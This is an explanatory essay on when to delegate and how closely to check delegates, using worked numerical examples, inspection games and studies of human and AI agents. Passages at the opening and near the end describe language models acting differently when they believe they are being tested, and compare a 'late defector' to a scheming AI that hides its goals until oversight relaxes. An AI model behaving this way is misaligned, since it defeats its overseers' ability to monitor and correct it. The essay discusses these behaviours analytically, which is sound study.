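Part of this expectation no longer holds for language models, because some current models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Monitoring can therefore change what an artificial delegate does, as well as what its user finds out. But this effect is closer to the economists' mechanism than to crowding out, since a model that follows the rules more carefully under observation resembles the students who clicked further when an audit was likely.

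Crowding out would require the opposite, that a model works less well because its user checks it. This might happen even if the model has nothing like hurt feelings. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of resentful employees and descriptions of the Falk and Kosfeld game, so a model playing the game might give less under a minimum because people do. That result would be little evidence about ordinary work. A better test would be to give a model the same programming tasks many times, randomly vary what the instructions mention about supervision, and count the errors. The wording would need care, because "I'll check everything, since you make so many mistakes" differs from "a colleague reviews all changes" in more than the amount of checking.

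Even if such an effect exists, it would probably carry over to later tasks less than it does among people. Paolo may still be annoyed next month that Ana went through his contracts. A model that keeps no record between sessions starts the next task with no trace of the last inspection, and its user can usually monitor it without telling it. An agent that works on one project for weeks and rereads its own notes is more like Paolo, because its notes may record every time somebody overruled it.

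## Doing it oneself, delegating, or delegating under watch

Checking a delegate's work takes time even when the delegate doesn't mind, and sometimes the delegator would do better to spend that time on the task itself. Suppose the foundation that funded Ana's workshop wants a financial report by Friday. She can write it herself, leave it to Paolo, or have Paolo write it and read his draft before he sends it. She has to consider how reliable each of them is and how much of her time each option would take.

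### Comparing the delegate with oneself

In *Principles of trust for MAS*, Castelfranchi and Falcone make the degree of trust the basis for a rational decision whether to delegate. Their inequality compares what the delegator can expect from delegating with what she can expect from doing the task herself. In simplified notation, she should delegate if

p × D⁺ + (1 − p) × D⁻ > q × S⁺ + (1 − q) × S⁻

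Here p is the probability she assigns to the delegate succeeding, and q is the probability she assigns to succeeding herself. D⁺ and D⁻ are the values to her of success and failure when she delegates, after subtracting her costs. S⁺ and S⁻ are the corresponding values when she does the task herself.

Suppose a correct report is worth 100 points to Ana and a faulty one costs her 50, on a scale that combines money, time and embarrassment. Writing the report takes 30 points' worth of her time, and she gets it right with probability 0.95. Briefing Paolo takes only 5 points' worth. The two sides are then:

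- doing it herself: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 − 30 = 62.5
- delegating: p × 100 − (1 − p) × 50 − 5 = 150p − 55

Delegating is better if p is above about 0.78, so Ana should leave the report to Paolo even if he is noticeably less reliable than she is. Delegating saves her 25 points of work, and a correct report is worth 150 points more than a faulty one, so she can accept a success rate up to 25/150, or about 17 percentage points, below her own. If briefing him took as long as writing the report, she would need somebody at least as reliable as herself.

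Castelfranchi and Falcone also give a simpler rule: a person trusts enough to delegate when the risk she accepts in case of failure is smaller than the utility she expects from success. They add that the full equation is more complex because it must include the alternatives. For Ana, delegating has a positive expected value once p exceeds about 0.37, but at 0.5 it would bring her 20 points and she would give up an alternative worth 62.5. The simpler rule suits someone who knows nothing about accounts and can only choose between Paolo's report and no report.

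### Adding the option of watching

Now suppose Ana reads Paolo's draft before he sends it. Reading costs her another 10 points. She expects to notice 80% of faulty drafts and to repair 90% of those she notices, at a cost of 20 points per attempt. Out of 100 faulty drafts, she would therefore notice 80 and repair 72. Her expected value is

150 × [p + 0.72 × (1 − p)] − 50 − 5 − 10 − 16 × (1 − p) = 27 + 58p

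The 16 is the average number of points lost to repairs per faulty draft, since she attempts a repair in 80% of cases and loses 20 points each time. The table compares the three options.

| Paolo's reliability (p) | Ana writes it | Paolo writes it, unwatched | Paolo writes it, and Ana reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | **62.5** | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.70 | 62.5 | 50.0 | **67.6** |
| 0.80 | 62.5 | 65.0 | **73.4** |
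| 0.90 | 62.5 | **80.0** | 79.2 |
| 0.95 | 62.5 | **87.5** | 82.1 |

Setting 27 + 58p equal to 62.5 gives p ≈ 0.61, and setting 27 + 58p equal to 150p − 55 gives p ≈ 0.89. Ana should write the report herself if p is below 0.61, delegate under watch if it is between 0.61 and 0.89, and delegate without watching if it is above 0.89.

Within the middle band, the check has two roles. If p is between 0.61 and 0.78, Ana would delegate only if she could check, so if Paolo objects to the check, he is objecting to the condition on which he gets the job. If p is between 0.78 and 0.89, she would rather delegate without checking than write the report herself, and the check just improves the result. Paolo has a slightly better case here for asking her not to check, since she would lose less by agreeing.

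The upper threshold depends on whether reading the drafts is worthwhile for Ana. Reading a faulty draft saves her 92 points on average, before counting the reading itself, because she recovers 108 points of value and loses 16 to repairs. She loses 10 points by reading any draft, faulty or not, so reading is worthwhile if more than 10/92, or about 11%, of drafts are faulty. This comparison depends on her skill at reading reports, but not on her skill at writing them.

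There is a middle band only if she reads well enough. If she notices a share k of the faults, reading saves 115k points per faulty draft. At p ≈ 0.78, where writing the report herself and delegating unwatched are equally good, about 22% of drafts are faulty, so reading is worth the 10 points it takes only if k is above about 0.4. If she notices fewer faults than that, perhaps because she is skimming a report she doesn't understand, watching is never the best option, however reliable Paolo is. She should then either write the report herself or trust him with it.

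### When watching changes the delegate

The calculation assumes that Paolo is equally reliable whether or not Ana reads his draft. Some delegates work less well under control, as the generous participants in Falk and Kosfeld's game did. Suppose p is 0.80 when Ana leaves him alone, so that delegating without watching is worth 65 points. Delegating under watch is worth 27 + 58p, which is more than 65 only if p stays above about 0.655 when she watches him.

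That is a fairly large drop, since Paolo's share of faulty drafts would have to rise from 20% to nearly 35%. The size of the tolerable drop depends on how reliable he was to begin with, and it is largest near the point where the other two options are equally good.

| Reliability when unwatched | Best option without watching | Watching pays if p stays above | Drop that Ana can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
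| 0.65 | Ana writes it | 0.612 | 0.038 |
| 0.70 | Ana writes it | 0.612 | 0.088 |
| 0.80 | Paolo writes it | 0.655 | 0.145 |
| 0.85 | Paolo writes it | 0.784 | 0.066 |

With a delegate at 0.85, even modest resentment would make the check a mistake. With one at 0.65, a smaller loss of motivation would be enough to make it a mistake, but Ana should then write the report herself instead of letting him write it unchecked.

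Watching can also make a delegate more careful. If Paolo gets 92% of reports right when left alone, he is above the upper threshold, and reading his drafts would waste Ana's time if it didn't change his reliability. But if knowing that she would read them raised his reliability above about 96.6%, reading them would be worth her time. She would then find almost no errors and might conclude that the check was pointless, even though it was the reason he made so few.

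### A limit on acceptable damage

A 1% chance of losing 5,000 points has the same expected value as a certain loss of 50. Castelfranchi and Falcone think that people and good artificial decision makers need more than expected value, so they add a threshold of acceptable damage. It rules out an option if its failure would be too harmful, however unlikely the failure and however large the possible gain. The threshold varies between agents, so two people with the same beliefs about Paolo may reasonably decide differently.

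A limit like this makes sense for losses from which there is no recovery. If a faulty report would bankrupt Ana, it would be little comfort that delegating pays on average over many reports, because she wouldn't be there to write the others. For ordinary losses, however, a limit that ignores probability can give strange advice. In the example, the worst outcomes are:

- a loss of 55 if Paolo fails unwatched
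- a loss of 80 if Ana writes the report and fails
- a loss of 85 if she finds a fault in Paolo's draft and can't repair it

If she refuses any option that could lose her more than 60 points, she has to leave the report to Paolo and not read it. Yet with p at 0.80, this option is the most likely to fail. The foundation has a 20% chance of getting a faulty report if she doesn't read the draft, 5.6% if she does, and 5% if she writes it herself. The limit would be more sensible if it covered only the harm done by a faulty report, not the time spent preventing it.

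Even for fatal losses, the limit has to take account of the alternatives. Audun Jøsang, who studies trust in computer systems, uses the example of a worn rope. Nobody should climb out of a window on it during a fire drill, but in a real fire it may be the best choice left. The rope is equally likely to break in both cases, and a fall would do the same damage. Someone who rejected the rope because it exceeded a fixed limit, without applying that limit to staying in the building, would die in the fire.

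A personal threshold can also depend on what kind of failure the delegator fears. The economist Ernst Fehr distinguishes a dislike of risk from betrayal aversion, a greater reluctance to risk being cheated than to risk equally likely bad luck. Ana might accept a 20% chance that a software fault will ruin the report but not a 20% chance that Paolo will falsify it, even if the foundation would react the same way. The inequality can represent this if D⁻ is lower for betrayal than for bad luck, though she then needs to estimate the two probabilities separately.

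### How much to find out first

Ana could improve her estimate of p by telephoning Paolo's former employer or asking to see an old report. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that she should stop collecting such evidence when the improvement in her decision would no longer be worth the trouble. A delegator who continues past that point ends up with more trust in the delegate than she needed. They distinguish this from over-confidence, in which she overrates the delegate, or judges him correctly but accepts too much risk.

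Ana can use the three options to calculate how much a telephone call to Paolo's former employer is worth. Suppose she thinks that Paolo's reliability is either 0.65 or 0.95, with equal probability. The average is 0.80, so without more evidence she should delegate under watch, reading his draft, and expect 73.4 points. If the former employer could tell her which figure was right, she would delegate without watching in the good case, for 87.5 points, and read his draft in the bad case, for 64.7. The average of these is 76.1, so the call is worth up to 2.7 points to her.

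If Ana is unsure only whether Paolo's reliability is 0.75 or 0.85, the call has no value for this report, because she should read his draft in both cases. Evidence about a delegate is useful only if it could move her estimate of his reliability across a threshold where her best choice changes. Ana may therefore have no reason to find out more about Paolo even when she is very uncertain about him, and a good reason to when she is fairly sure that his reliability is close to the threshold of 0.89.

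### Software agents that choose among controls

Instead of reading the draft, Ana could give Paolo a reason to write it carefully. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2011), in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a model in which software agents choose among several forms of control. A delegate in the model can make a high or a low effort, which affects the chance of success but doesn't determine the result. For each candidate, the delegator considers four ways of delegating:

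- a flat payment, with no attention to effort
- a payment that depends on the result
- monitoring the delegate's effort and paying according to what it observes
- a payment that depends on the result, reduced to reflect what the delegate stands to gain or lose in reputation

It can also abstain, if no candidate offers it enough.

A flat payment may fail to secure high effort. In Burnett and colleagues' simulation, high effort costs the delegate 2 units and low effort costs 1, and the delegate takes part only if it comes out at least 1 ahead. A flat payment of 3 is enough to cover high effort, but the delegate can take the money, make a low effort and come out 2 ahead.

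Now suppose that high effort succeeds 90% of the time and low effort 60%. If the delegator pays 3.33 for success and nothing for failure, the delegate nets 1 with either level of effort, and paying slightly more for success makes high effort the better choice. The delegator still pays only about 3 on average. It gets high effort without watching, provided it knows the two success rates.

It can learn those rates only by observing effort as well as results, and in the simulation each observation costs 2. The agents in the model monitor to tie the payment to effort and to learn what that effort achieves. They don't repair anything, whereas Ana reads the draft to save this report. To decide whether monitoring is worth its cost, an agent calculates how observing one success and one failure would change its trust, and how much its expected payoff from the next delegation could change as a result.

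Reputation gives delegates in the model an incentive to succeed because less reliable ones have to accept a smaller surplus to compete. Suppose the best candidate in a group succeeds 90% of the time and asks for a surplus of 1. The expected loss from using it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A candidate with a reputation for succeeding 80% of the time can match this only by asking for 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Suppose one more success would raise its reputation to 82% and a failure would lower it to 75%. It could then ask for about 0.56 next time if it succeeds, but only 0.4 if it fails. Succeeding rather than failing is therefore worth about 0.16 to this candidate, before any bonus from the delegator. With only one candidate, this incentive disappears because the delegator has nobody else to turn to.

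Burnett and colleagues tested the model with 40 delegators and 500 potential delegates over 500 rounds. The agents met in groups of ten that broke up after five rounds, and newcomers constantly replaced agents who left. A delegator scored 12 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for abstaining.

| Forms of delegation available | Delegator's average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| Flat payment only | 1.8 |
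| Payment by result, without monitoring | About 0 |
| Payment by result, with or without monitoring | About 2.4 by the end |
| The same, plus reputational incentives | About 3.6 |

Payment by result did worst when delegators couldn't monitor, because they never learned what high and low effort achieved and so couldn't design good contracts. When they could monitor, they did so often at first and less as they learned, but there were always newcomers, so they never stopped entirely. The further gain from reputation is harder to interpret because delegators subtract the reputational incentive from what they pay, so part of their gain may have come from paying delegates less rather than from better work.

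The simulation also shows how monitoring can prevent a deadlock. Agents that don't trust each other enough to delegate never see each other work, so they get no evidence that could build trust. If Ana put Paolo at 0.70 and couldn't read his draft, she would be in the same position. She would write the report herself and have no more evidence about him next year.

Abstaining in this model differs from doing the task oneself, because an agent that abstains gets nothing or falls back on delegating a less risky task for a smaller payoff. Ana's alternative is to do the task herself, which is worth 62.5, so she can be much more selective about delegating. The simulated delegates also don't resent monitoring, so the results can't show whether the same mixture of controls would work in an office.

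### Choosing whom to watch

Ana may have several possible delegates, and some will be easier to assess than others. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for an AI agent with a task:

1. complete it alone
2. delegate it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows
3. delegate it to another agent that it has come to trust
4. delegate it to an agent with which it has never worked

The three-option model applies to each of the last three, which differ in how much the delegator knows about p. A sub-agent known to succeed 70% of the time needs watching, while an unfamiliar agent with excellent references may not. Familiarity therefore doesn't determine how closely to watch an agent, but mainly saves the delegator the effort of finding out p.

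Tomašev and colleagues also expect the cost of monitoring to affect whether an AI or a human gets the job. Routine work by an AI agent may be easy to monitor, but where mistakes have serious consequences, rigorous checks may cost so much that a human is cheaper overall. Suppose Ana can give the report to a program for 5 points, with p at 0.80, or to an accountant for 15 points, with p at 0.90. If reading a draft costs her 10 points, the program under watch is worth 73.4 and the accountant unwatched is worth 70. If she instead has to trace every figure in the program's draft, which costs 20 points, the program under watch falls to 63.4 and the accountant becomes the better choice.

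### Judging oneself

All these comparisons depend on q, the delegator's estimate of her own chances. Ana puts hers at 0.95. If she really gets only 80% of such reports right, writing the report herself is worth 40 points instead of 62.5, and she should delegate under watch to anyone with p above about 0.22. Each percentage point of error in q moves the threshold by about 2.6 percentage points. The effect is this large because she bears the full loss from her own failures but can repair most of Paolo's.

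But a person who overrates her accounting probably overrates her ability to check accounts too. If Ana is worse at both than she thinks, watching is also worth less than 27 + 58p, and the best response may be to leave a good delegate alone or have Marta read the draft. Under the formula, watching even a delegate who always fails is better than having no report, because the formula assumes that Ana can fix most of his failures. Someone who couldn't write the report herself probably couldn't fix them either.

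*Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), by John Lee and Neville Moray, is the classic study of how people weigh their trust in a delegate against their confidence in themselves. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose pumps and heater they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They generally used the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and took over when the opposite was true. But some leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, however they rated their trust and self-confidence.

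This is close to what the inequality implies. When success and failure differ in value by the same amount whoever does the task, the inequality reduces to a rule about the difference between p and q. For Ana, p − q has to be greater than about −0.17, a figure that comes from the work she saves by delegating. A leaning towards manual control may similarly reflect how much a person minds the effort. It may also be prejudice, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The pattern also doesn't show that people chose well, since someone can act consistently on mistaken ratings.

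In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Andreas Fügener and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI system classify images, and either side could pass images to the other. The combination did better than the AI alone when the AI decided which images to hand over, but there was no such benefit when people decided. People didn't seem to dislike the AI, and they sensibly tried to keep the images they could handle and pass on the rest. They failed because they couldn't tell which images they could handle.

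A person can know her average success rate and still have this problem. Suppose half of a set of images are easy and half are hard. She gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 80% of each right. If she does the easy images herself and delegates the hard ones, together they get 87.5% right. If she can't tell which are which and delegates half of the images at random, they get 77.5% right, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI. Ana's 0.95 is also an average. It may be 0.99 for a report with ten receipts and 0.7 for a report in three currencies, in which case she should decide separately for each.

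People can misjudge their own performance when they work with AI help. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A person who credits herself with a result she got with AI help will overestimate q in the inequality the next time she considers working alone.

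People can misjudge the time and effort that delegating takes, as well as the probabilities. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for 246 tasks by 16 software developers. The developers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time. The tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect now. The misjudgement is more likely to have lasted, because it concerned the developers' sense of their own time. Writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result may feel like less work than doing the task, even when they take longer.

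An AI agent deciding whether to delegate needs the same self-knowledge. The system in Fügener and colleagues' experiment delegated well because its confidence in its answer for each image was a useful guide to whether it was right. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. A model that estimates its chance of success at 0.95 when it is really 0.80 will keep tasks it should hand over, just as Ana would.

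Ana can correct her estimate by keeping a record. If the foundation has returned two of her last twenty reports because of errors, 0.90 is a better guess than 0.95. Writing the report herself is then worth 55 points, and the threshold for delegating under watch falls from 0.61 to about 0.48. Twenty reports are a small sample, and the foundation may have missed some errors, but the record is better evidence than her impression that she is careful.

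## How closely control should follow confidence

Suppose Paolo now makes all the bookings for Ana's team, about 40 a month. A record of his work can help her decide when to stop checking his bookings. If nothing else changes, her control should fall as her confidence rises, so she would read every booking in his first weeks, perhaps half after a few months, and hardly any after a good year. But her confidence in Paolo is only one of four things that determine whether a check is worth making.

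### When a check pays

For a single piece of work, a check pays if

f × d × G > k

Here f is the chance that the work is faulty, d is the chance that the check catches the fault, G is the net gain from repairing it (the loss avoided minus the cost of the repair), and k is the cost of the check. Confidence in the delegate affects only f. The threshold at which Ana stopped reading Paolo's financial reports follows from this rule. The table applies the rule to two kinds of booking.

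| | Refundable hotel room | Non-refundable hall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the booking is faulty | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that Ana catches the fault | 80% | 80% |
| Net gain from repairing it | €20 | €3,000 |
| Expected gain from a check | €1.60 | €24 |
| Cost of a check | €4 | €4 |
| Fault rate above which checking pays | 25% | 0.17% |

Paolo makes a tenth as many mistakes with halls as with hotel rooms, yet Ana should read his hall bookings and not his hotel bookings. She could stop reading the hall bookings only if she believed he got at least 599 out of 600 right, and his record can hardly show that. If he had booked 100 halls without a mistake, his true error rate could still easily be 2%. She would need to see about 1,800 bookings without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 600.

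G is large for the hall mainly because nobody can undo the booking. If Paolo reserves a hotel room for the wrong night, the guest can usually change it later, so catching the mistake early saves only some trouble. With the hall, the money is gone once he signs, so she has to check first. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how tightly a delegator controls it. An AI agent that executes a trade, deletes a database or emails someone outside the organisation needs stricter limits than one that drafts the email or flags a database entry.

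Ana can also vary how thoroughly she reads. Suppose every seven minutes of reading halves the chance that she misses a mistake. She should stop when another minute would prevent less expected loss than her time is worth. If Paolo's error rate halves, she should stop seven minutes sooner, and if the stakes double, she should stop seven minutes later. An assistant who makes half as many mistakes but handles contracts worth twice as much should therefore get the same scrutiny as before. Promotion often raises the stakes in this way as employees become more reliable, which may be one reason good employees sometimes feel that nobody comes to trust them.

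### Taking back only the part in doubt

A single fault rate doesn't show where the faults come from. As Falcone and Castelfranchi put it, a delegator may trust some of a delegate's capabilities but not others. She can then take back just the part of the task she doubts the delegate can do.

This can make a large difference to the cost of control. Suppose 10 of every 100 bookings are faulty and each fault costs €50. Paolo chose an unsuitable hotel in eight of the ten, and in the other two he chose well but entered something wrongly. Checking his choice takes €1 worth of Ana's time, and comparing all the details with the original request takes another €3 worth. If she catches 80% of each kind of fault, checking the choice saves an average of €3.20 per booking and costs €1, while checking the details saves €0.80 and costs €3. If she always did both, she would only break even, and might conclude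 that checking Paolo's work was a waste of time.

Ana's checks are more useful if he can tell which of his bookings might be wrong. Suppose he marks 20 of the 100 bookings as doubtful, and these include eight of the ten faulty ones. The fault rate is then 40% in the marked bookings and 2.5% in the rest, so Ana can find most of the faults by reading a fifth of the bookings. A delegate who knows when he is unsure may therefore need less control than one who makes slightly fewer mistakes but is equally confident about everything.

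To use any of this, Ana has to know why bookings fail. She can't learn that from Paolo's overall success rate, so she has to look into at least some of the failures. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper gives no method for doing so, and it leaves the merging of their theories of trust and delegation to later work.

### Changing the terms during the work

Ana sets the terms based on the evidence she has at the start, but that evidence changes. Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of adjustable autonomy, either side can increase or reduce the delegate's autonomy.

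| | Narrowing the delegation | Widening the delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | After two poor choices, she asks to see the options before Paolo books | After a good season, she lets him book without asking |
| **Paolo** | He doesn't know the city, so he asks her to choose | A strike begins, and he rebooks her stranded colleagues without waiting for approval |

They say a delegator makes an adjustment because of a crisis of trust, but a change in any of the four quantities in the rule can be reason enough. If the next guest is a government minister, G rises and she should look at the booking, even though her opinion of Paolo hasn't changed. If the booking site starts sending her one-line summaries, k falls and more checks become worthwhile.

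It can be reasonable to lose trust faster than one gains it. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that Paolo is careful, in which case 2% of his bookings will be faulty, and a 10% chance that he is careless, in which case 20% will be. She therefore expects 3.8% of his bookings to be faulty. After one faulty booking, she should raise the chance that he is careless to 53% and expect 11.5% to be faulty. It then takes about 11 faultless bookings to bring her back to her original estimate. Each success is weak evidence that he is careful, because a careless assistant also gets most bookings right, but a careless assistant is ten times as likely as a careful one to get a booking wrong.

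Whether she should do anything depends on the booking. A fault rate of 11.5% is still below the 25% at which checking refundable rooms becomes worthwhile. But for a train ticket where a repair would gain her €60, the threshold is about 8%, so she should start checking tickets after this one mistake. A mistake that anybody would have made, such as a double booking caused by a fault in the hotel's system, gives her no reason to trust Paolo less.

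The delegate notices some triggers first. One example from Tomašev and colleagues is an AI agent that discovers it will need more resources than its budget allows. It should say so before it runs out, much as Paolo should ask for help with the unfamiliar city. Narrowing his own role is usually safe because it only returns a decision to Ana, though if he returns every decision, she again makes all the decisions she meant to delegate. Widening his role requires the same kind of entitlement as critical help. In either case he has to judge himself well, just as the robot that Cantucci and colleagues built had to learn how far to trust its own reading of users.

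Changing the terms also has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that switching delegates mid-task wastes work and adds overhead, so a slightly better alternative may not be worth switching to. Ana might reasonably let Paolo finish the current set of bookings and tighten the terms for the next set.

### Checks as a source of evidence

The rule counts only the faults that a check repairs, but a check also shows Ana how well Paolo is doing. Suppose she stops reading train tickets in January, when 3% are faulty. By June he has twice as much work and 12% are faulty. She would want to start reading them again if she knew, but her estimate is still the one from January. She will hear about some failures anyway, because a colleague stranded on a platform will call, but she may never learn that a ticket was unnecessarily expensive.

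Estimates that are too low and estimates that are too high don't last equally long. If Ana underrates Paolo but still gives him work, she keeps checking, finds little wrong, and comes to think better of him. If she overrates him, she has stopped looking. (Underrating him does last if she refuses to delegate to him at all, as with the deadlocked agents in Burnett and colleagues' simulation.)

She can avoid this by reading a few tickets at random even when the rule advises against it. Suppose 40 tickets pass through Paolo's hands each month and she reads four. If 12% are faulty and she catches 80% of the faults in the tickets she reads, she has about a one in three chance of finding at least one in a month. With eight tickets, the chance is about 55%. This is slow, but she would never find any faults if she read no tickets. The selection should be random because if she reads only the odd-looking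 tickets, she'll learn how many of those are faulty and very little about the others.

The value of this evidence depends on how likely Paolo is to change and how much work he will still do for her. Evidence from his last booking before he leaves the company is worth nothing to her. For an AI agent that handles thousands of tasks, checking a small sample can be worth many times the effort. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitoring to keep updating the delegator's beliefs about each agent's chance of success, speed and cost, as well as catch failures in the current task.

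### Delegates who respond to the rate of checks

Overwork raises Paolo's fault rate whether or not Ana checks his work. If he is careless whenever he expects not to be caught, the rate also depends on how often she checks. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and they have used it to study smugglers, tax evaders and workers who shirk.

Suppose shirking on a booking gains Paolo 10 points if Ana doesn't check, and leaves him 40 points worse off if she does. A check costs Ana 5 points and saves her 50 if he has shirked. If she always checked, he would never shirk, and her checks would be wasted effort. If she never checked, he would always shirk, and she would do better to check. So neither can settle on one course of action. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching:

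- Paolo is indifferent when (1 − y) × 10 = y × 40, so Ana checks with probability y = 20%.
- Ana is indifferent when x × 50 = 5, so Paolo shirks with probability x = 10%.

Ana's rate of checking thus depends on Paolo's gains and losses, and his rate of shirking depends on her gains and losses. The 10% is also the fault rate at which Ana does equally well whether she checks or not. If Paolo shirked more often than that, she would check every time, and he would stop shirking.

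Oddly, a tougher penalty doesn't make Paolo shirk less. Suppose it leaves him 90 points worse off when Ana catches him. She now needs to check only 10% of the time, but he still shirks 10% of the time. He does shirk less if checking is easier for Ana. If she loses 2 points per check instead of 5, he shirks only 4% of the time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) reports that Tsebelis used the game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat an opponent who reacts to one's choices as if he were a fixed probability, like the weather.

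The paradox disappears if the delegator collects the penalty. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes an employer who pays a wage unless an inspection shows the worker shirked. If the work takes 10 points of effort, the wage is 50 and an inspection costs 5, the employer inspects 20% of the time and the worker shirks 10% of the time, as before. Doubling the wage halves both rates, because the employer saves twice as much by catching a shirker.

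Ana can do much better if she can commit to a checking rate. Suppose she announces that a random number generator will pick 21% of bookings and that she will read every one it picks. Paolo now loses slightly by shirking, so he doesn't, and Ana loses only about 1 point per booking to checking, compared with an average of 5 points per booking in the equilibrium without commitment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds something similar for an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain.

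Such a commitment is hard to keep, because once Paolo stops shirking, every check finds nothing, and Ana will be tempted to skip the next one. Ishikawa and Fontanari study a related problem in large groups of citizens and inspectors who imitate their more successful peers. In one result, when inspectors are very scarce and crime starts out below the rate at which inspecting is worthwhile, inspectors do better by not inspecting, and every citizen ends up committing crime. Under other conditions, harsh penalties suppress crime in their model, as common sense suggests, but so do penalties barely larger than the gain from crime, and penalties in between give the worst results.

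The inspection game describes the most calculating kind of delegate. In Dickinson and Villeval's experiment, about a quarter of the delegates did the full work even when they knew there would be no audit. Ana probably can't tell in advance which kind Paolo is. Committing to a rate of random checks has little downside for her if he is calculating, but he may resent the checks if he is conscientious, so she should explain that the computer chooses which bookings to check.

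### Checking less after a run of good work

In a continuing relationship, both sides have another reason to behave well, because each can respond to what the other did before. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled trust in such relationships as a way to check less often. Pairs of players meet for about 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Players lose 0.25 points when they check what their partner did.

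Tit-for-tat, a strategy for this game, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it has to check that move every round, which lowers its payoff. The trusting strategy starts the same way. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the trusting strategy cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Han and colleagues also included a late defector, which cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects.

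Over 50 rounds with a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat spends 12.5 points on checks, and the trusting strategy spends about 3.7. With a partner who defects late, tit-for-tat loses 1 point before detecting the defection, while the trusting strategy takes four rounds on average to detect it and loses 4 points. Trust therefore saves nearly 9 points if the partner keeps cooperating, but risks losing about 3 more if the partner defects. If the stakes were ten times as high and checks took the same number of points, trust would still save only about 9 points but would risk about 30.

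In Han and colleagues' model, successful strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100. When each check reduced the checker's payoff by a small or moderate amount, the trusting strategy was the most common, and the presence of trusting strategies generally increased cooperation. In short relationships with extremely high stakes, late defectors dominated. An intermediate rate of checks worked best, because frequent checks use up what trusting players save by checking less, and rare ones leave them exposed for too long. Trust reduced cooperation when checks had little effect on the checker's payoff but trusting players hardly ever made them.

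Their late defector knows exactly when the other side will relax, which Han and colleagues call the worst case for the truster. Ana should therefore not tell Paolo that she will stop reading after 20 good bookings, because a dishonest delegate would then know how long to wait. She can safely announce her rate of random checks, since knowing the rate is what deters him. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, compare the late defector to a scheming AI system, which appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues others once they relax their oversight.

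In that later paper, players can also defect by accident. A tit-for-tat player punishes every accident, its partner punishes the punishment, and cooperation collapses. A player using the trusting strategy doesn't see most accidents, so cooperation survives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2% or 3% of their moves. Cutting checks further, from 25% to 4% of rounds, reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in games where the temptation to defect is weaker or where defecting against a cooperator brings no gain.

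Missing an error can be an advantage in the model because a player who sees a defection retaliates, and the trusting strategy never trusts that partner again. Ana, by contrast, needs to see Paolo's errors to learn from them, and she can count a mistake as evidence and mention it politely. Someone who can't respond that way may be better off not looking for errors.

### AI agents that check one another

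Some AI agents already reduce their checks in this way. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put language models in a survival game for teams of four. Each agent knows a quarter of a password and can pay a coin to check another agent's part. Offering the right password frees the team, but an agent that offers a wrong one dies. If no agent offers a password, a random agent dies. Three of the agents were copies of the same model, and the fourth was a script whose reliability Chen controlled. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

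When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. If the teammate began to fail after a few good games, the models that had been checking less started to check more again.

After a single early failure, the models differed in which teammates they checked. GPT-5.1 directed nearly half of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% in the version without memory. Two Claude models checked the whole team more than when that teammate had never failed. Targeting one teammate takes less checking and follows the same logic as taking back only the part in doubt, but a general check makes sense if the failure could mean that the task is harder than expected.

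They used the evidence less well when failures came in pairs. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the teammate. When the two failures were far apart, it directed only 24% of its checks there, even though one of the failures was more recent than either of the consecutive ones. Two failures in a row may suggest a lasting problem, but a long run of good games afterwards ought to weaken that impression.

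The model that never came to trust its teammate scored worst whenever there were failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision. Chen concludes that requiring AI agents to check everything is not a safety policy, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from a game in which somebody dies every time the team hesitates. An agent preparing a bank transfer can usually wait a few minutes without much harm. The experiment does show that developers can measure how an agent responds to a teammate's record before they deploy the agent.

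### Calibrated trust and the autonomy of AI agents

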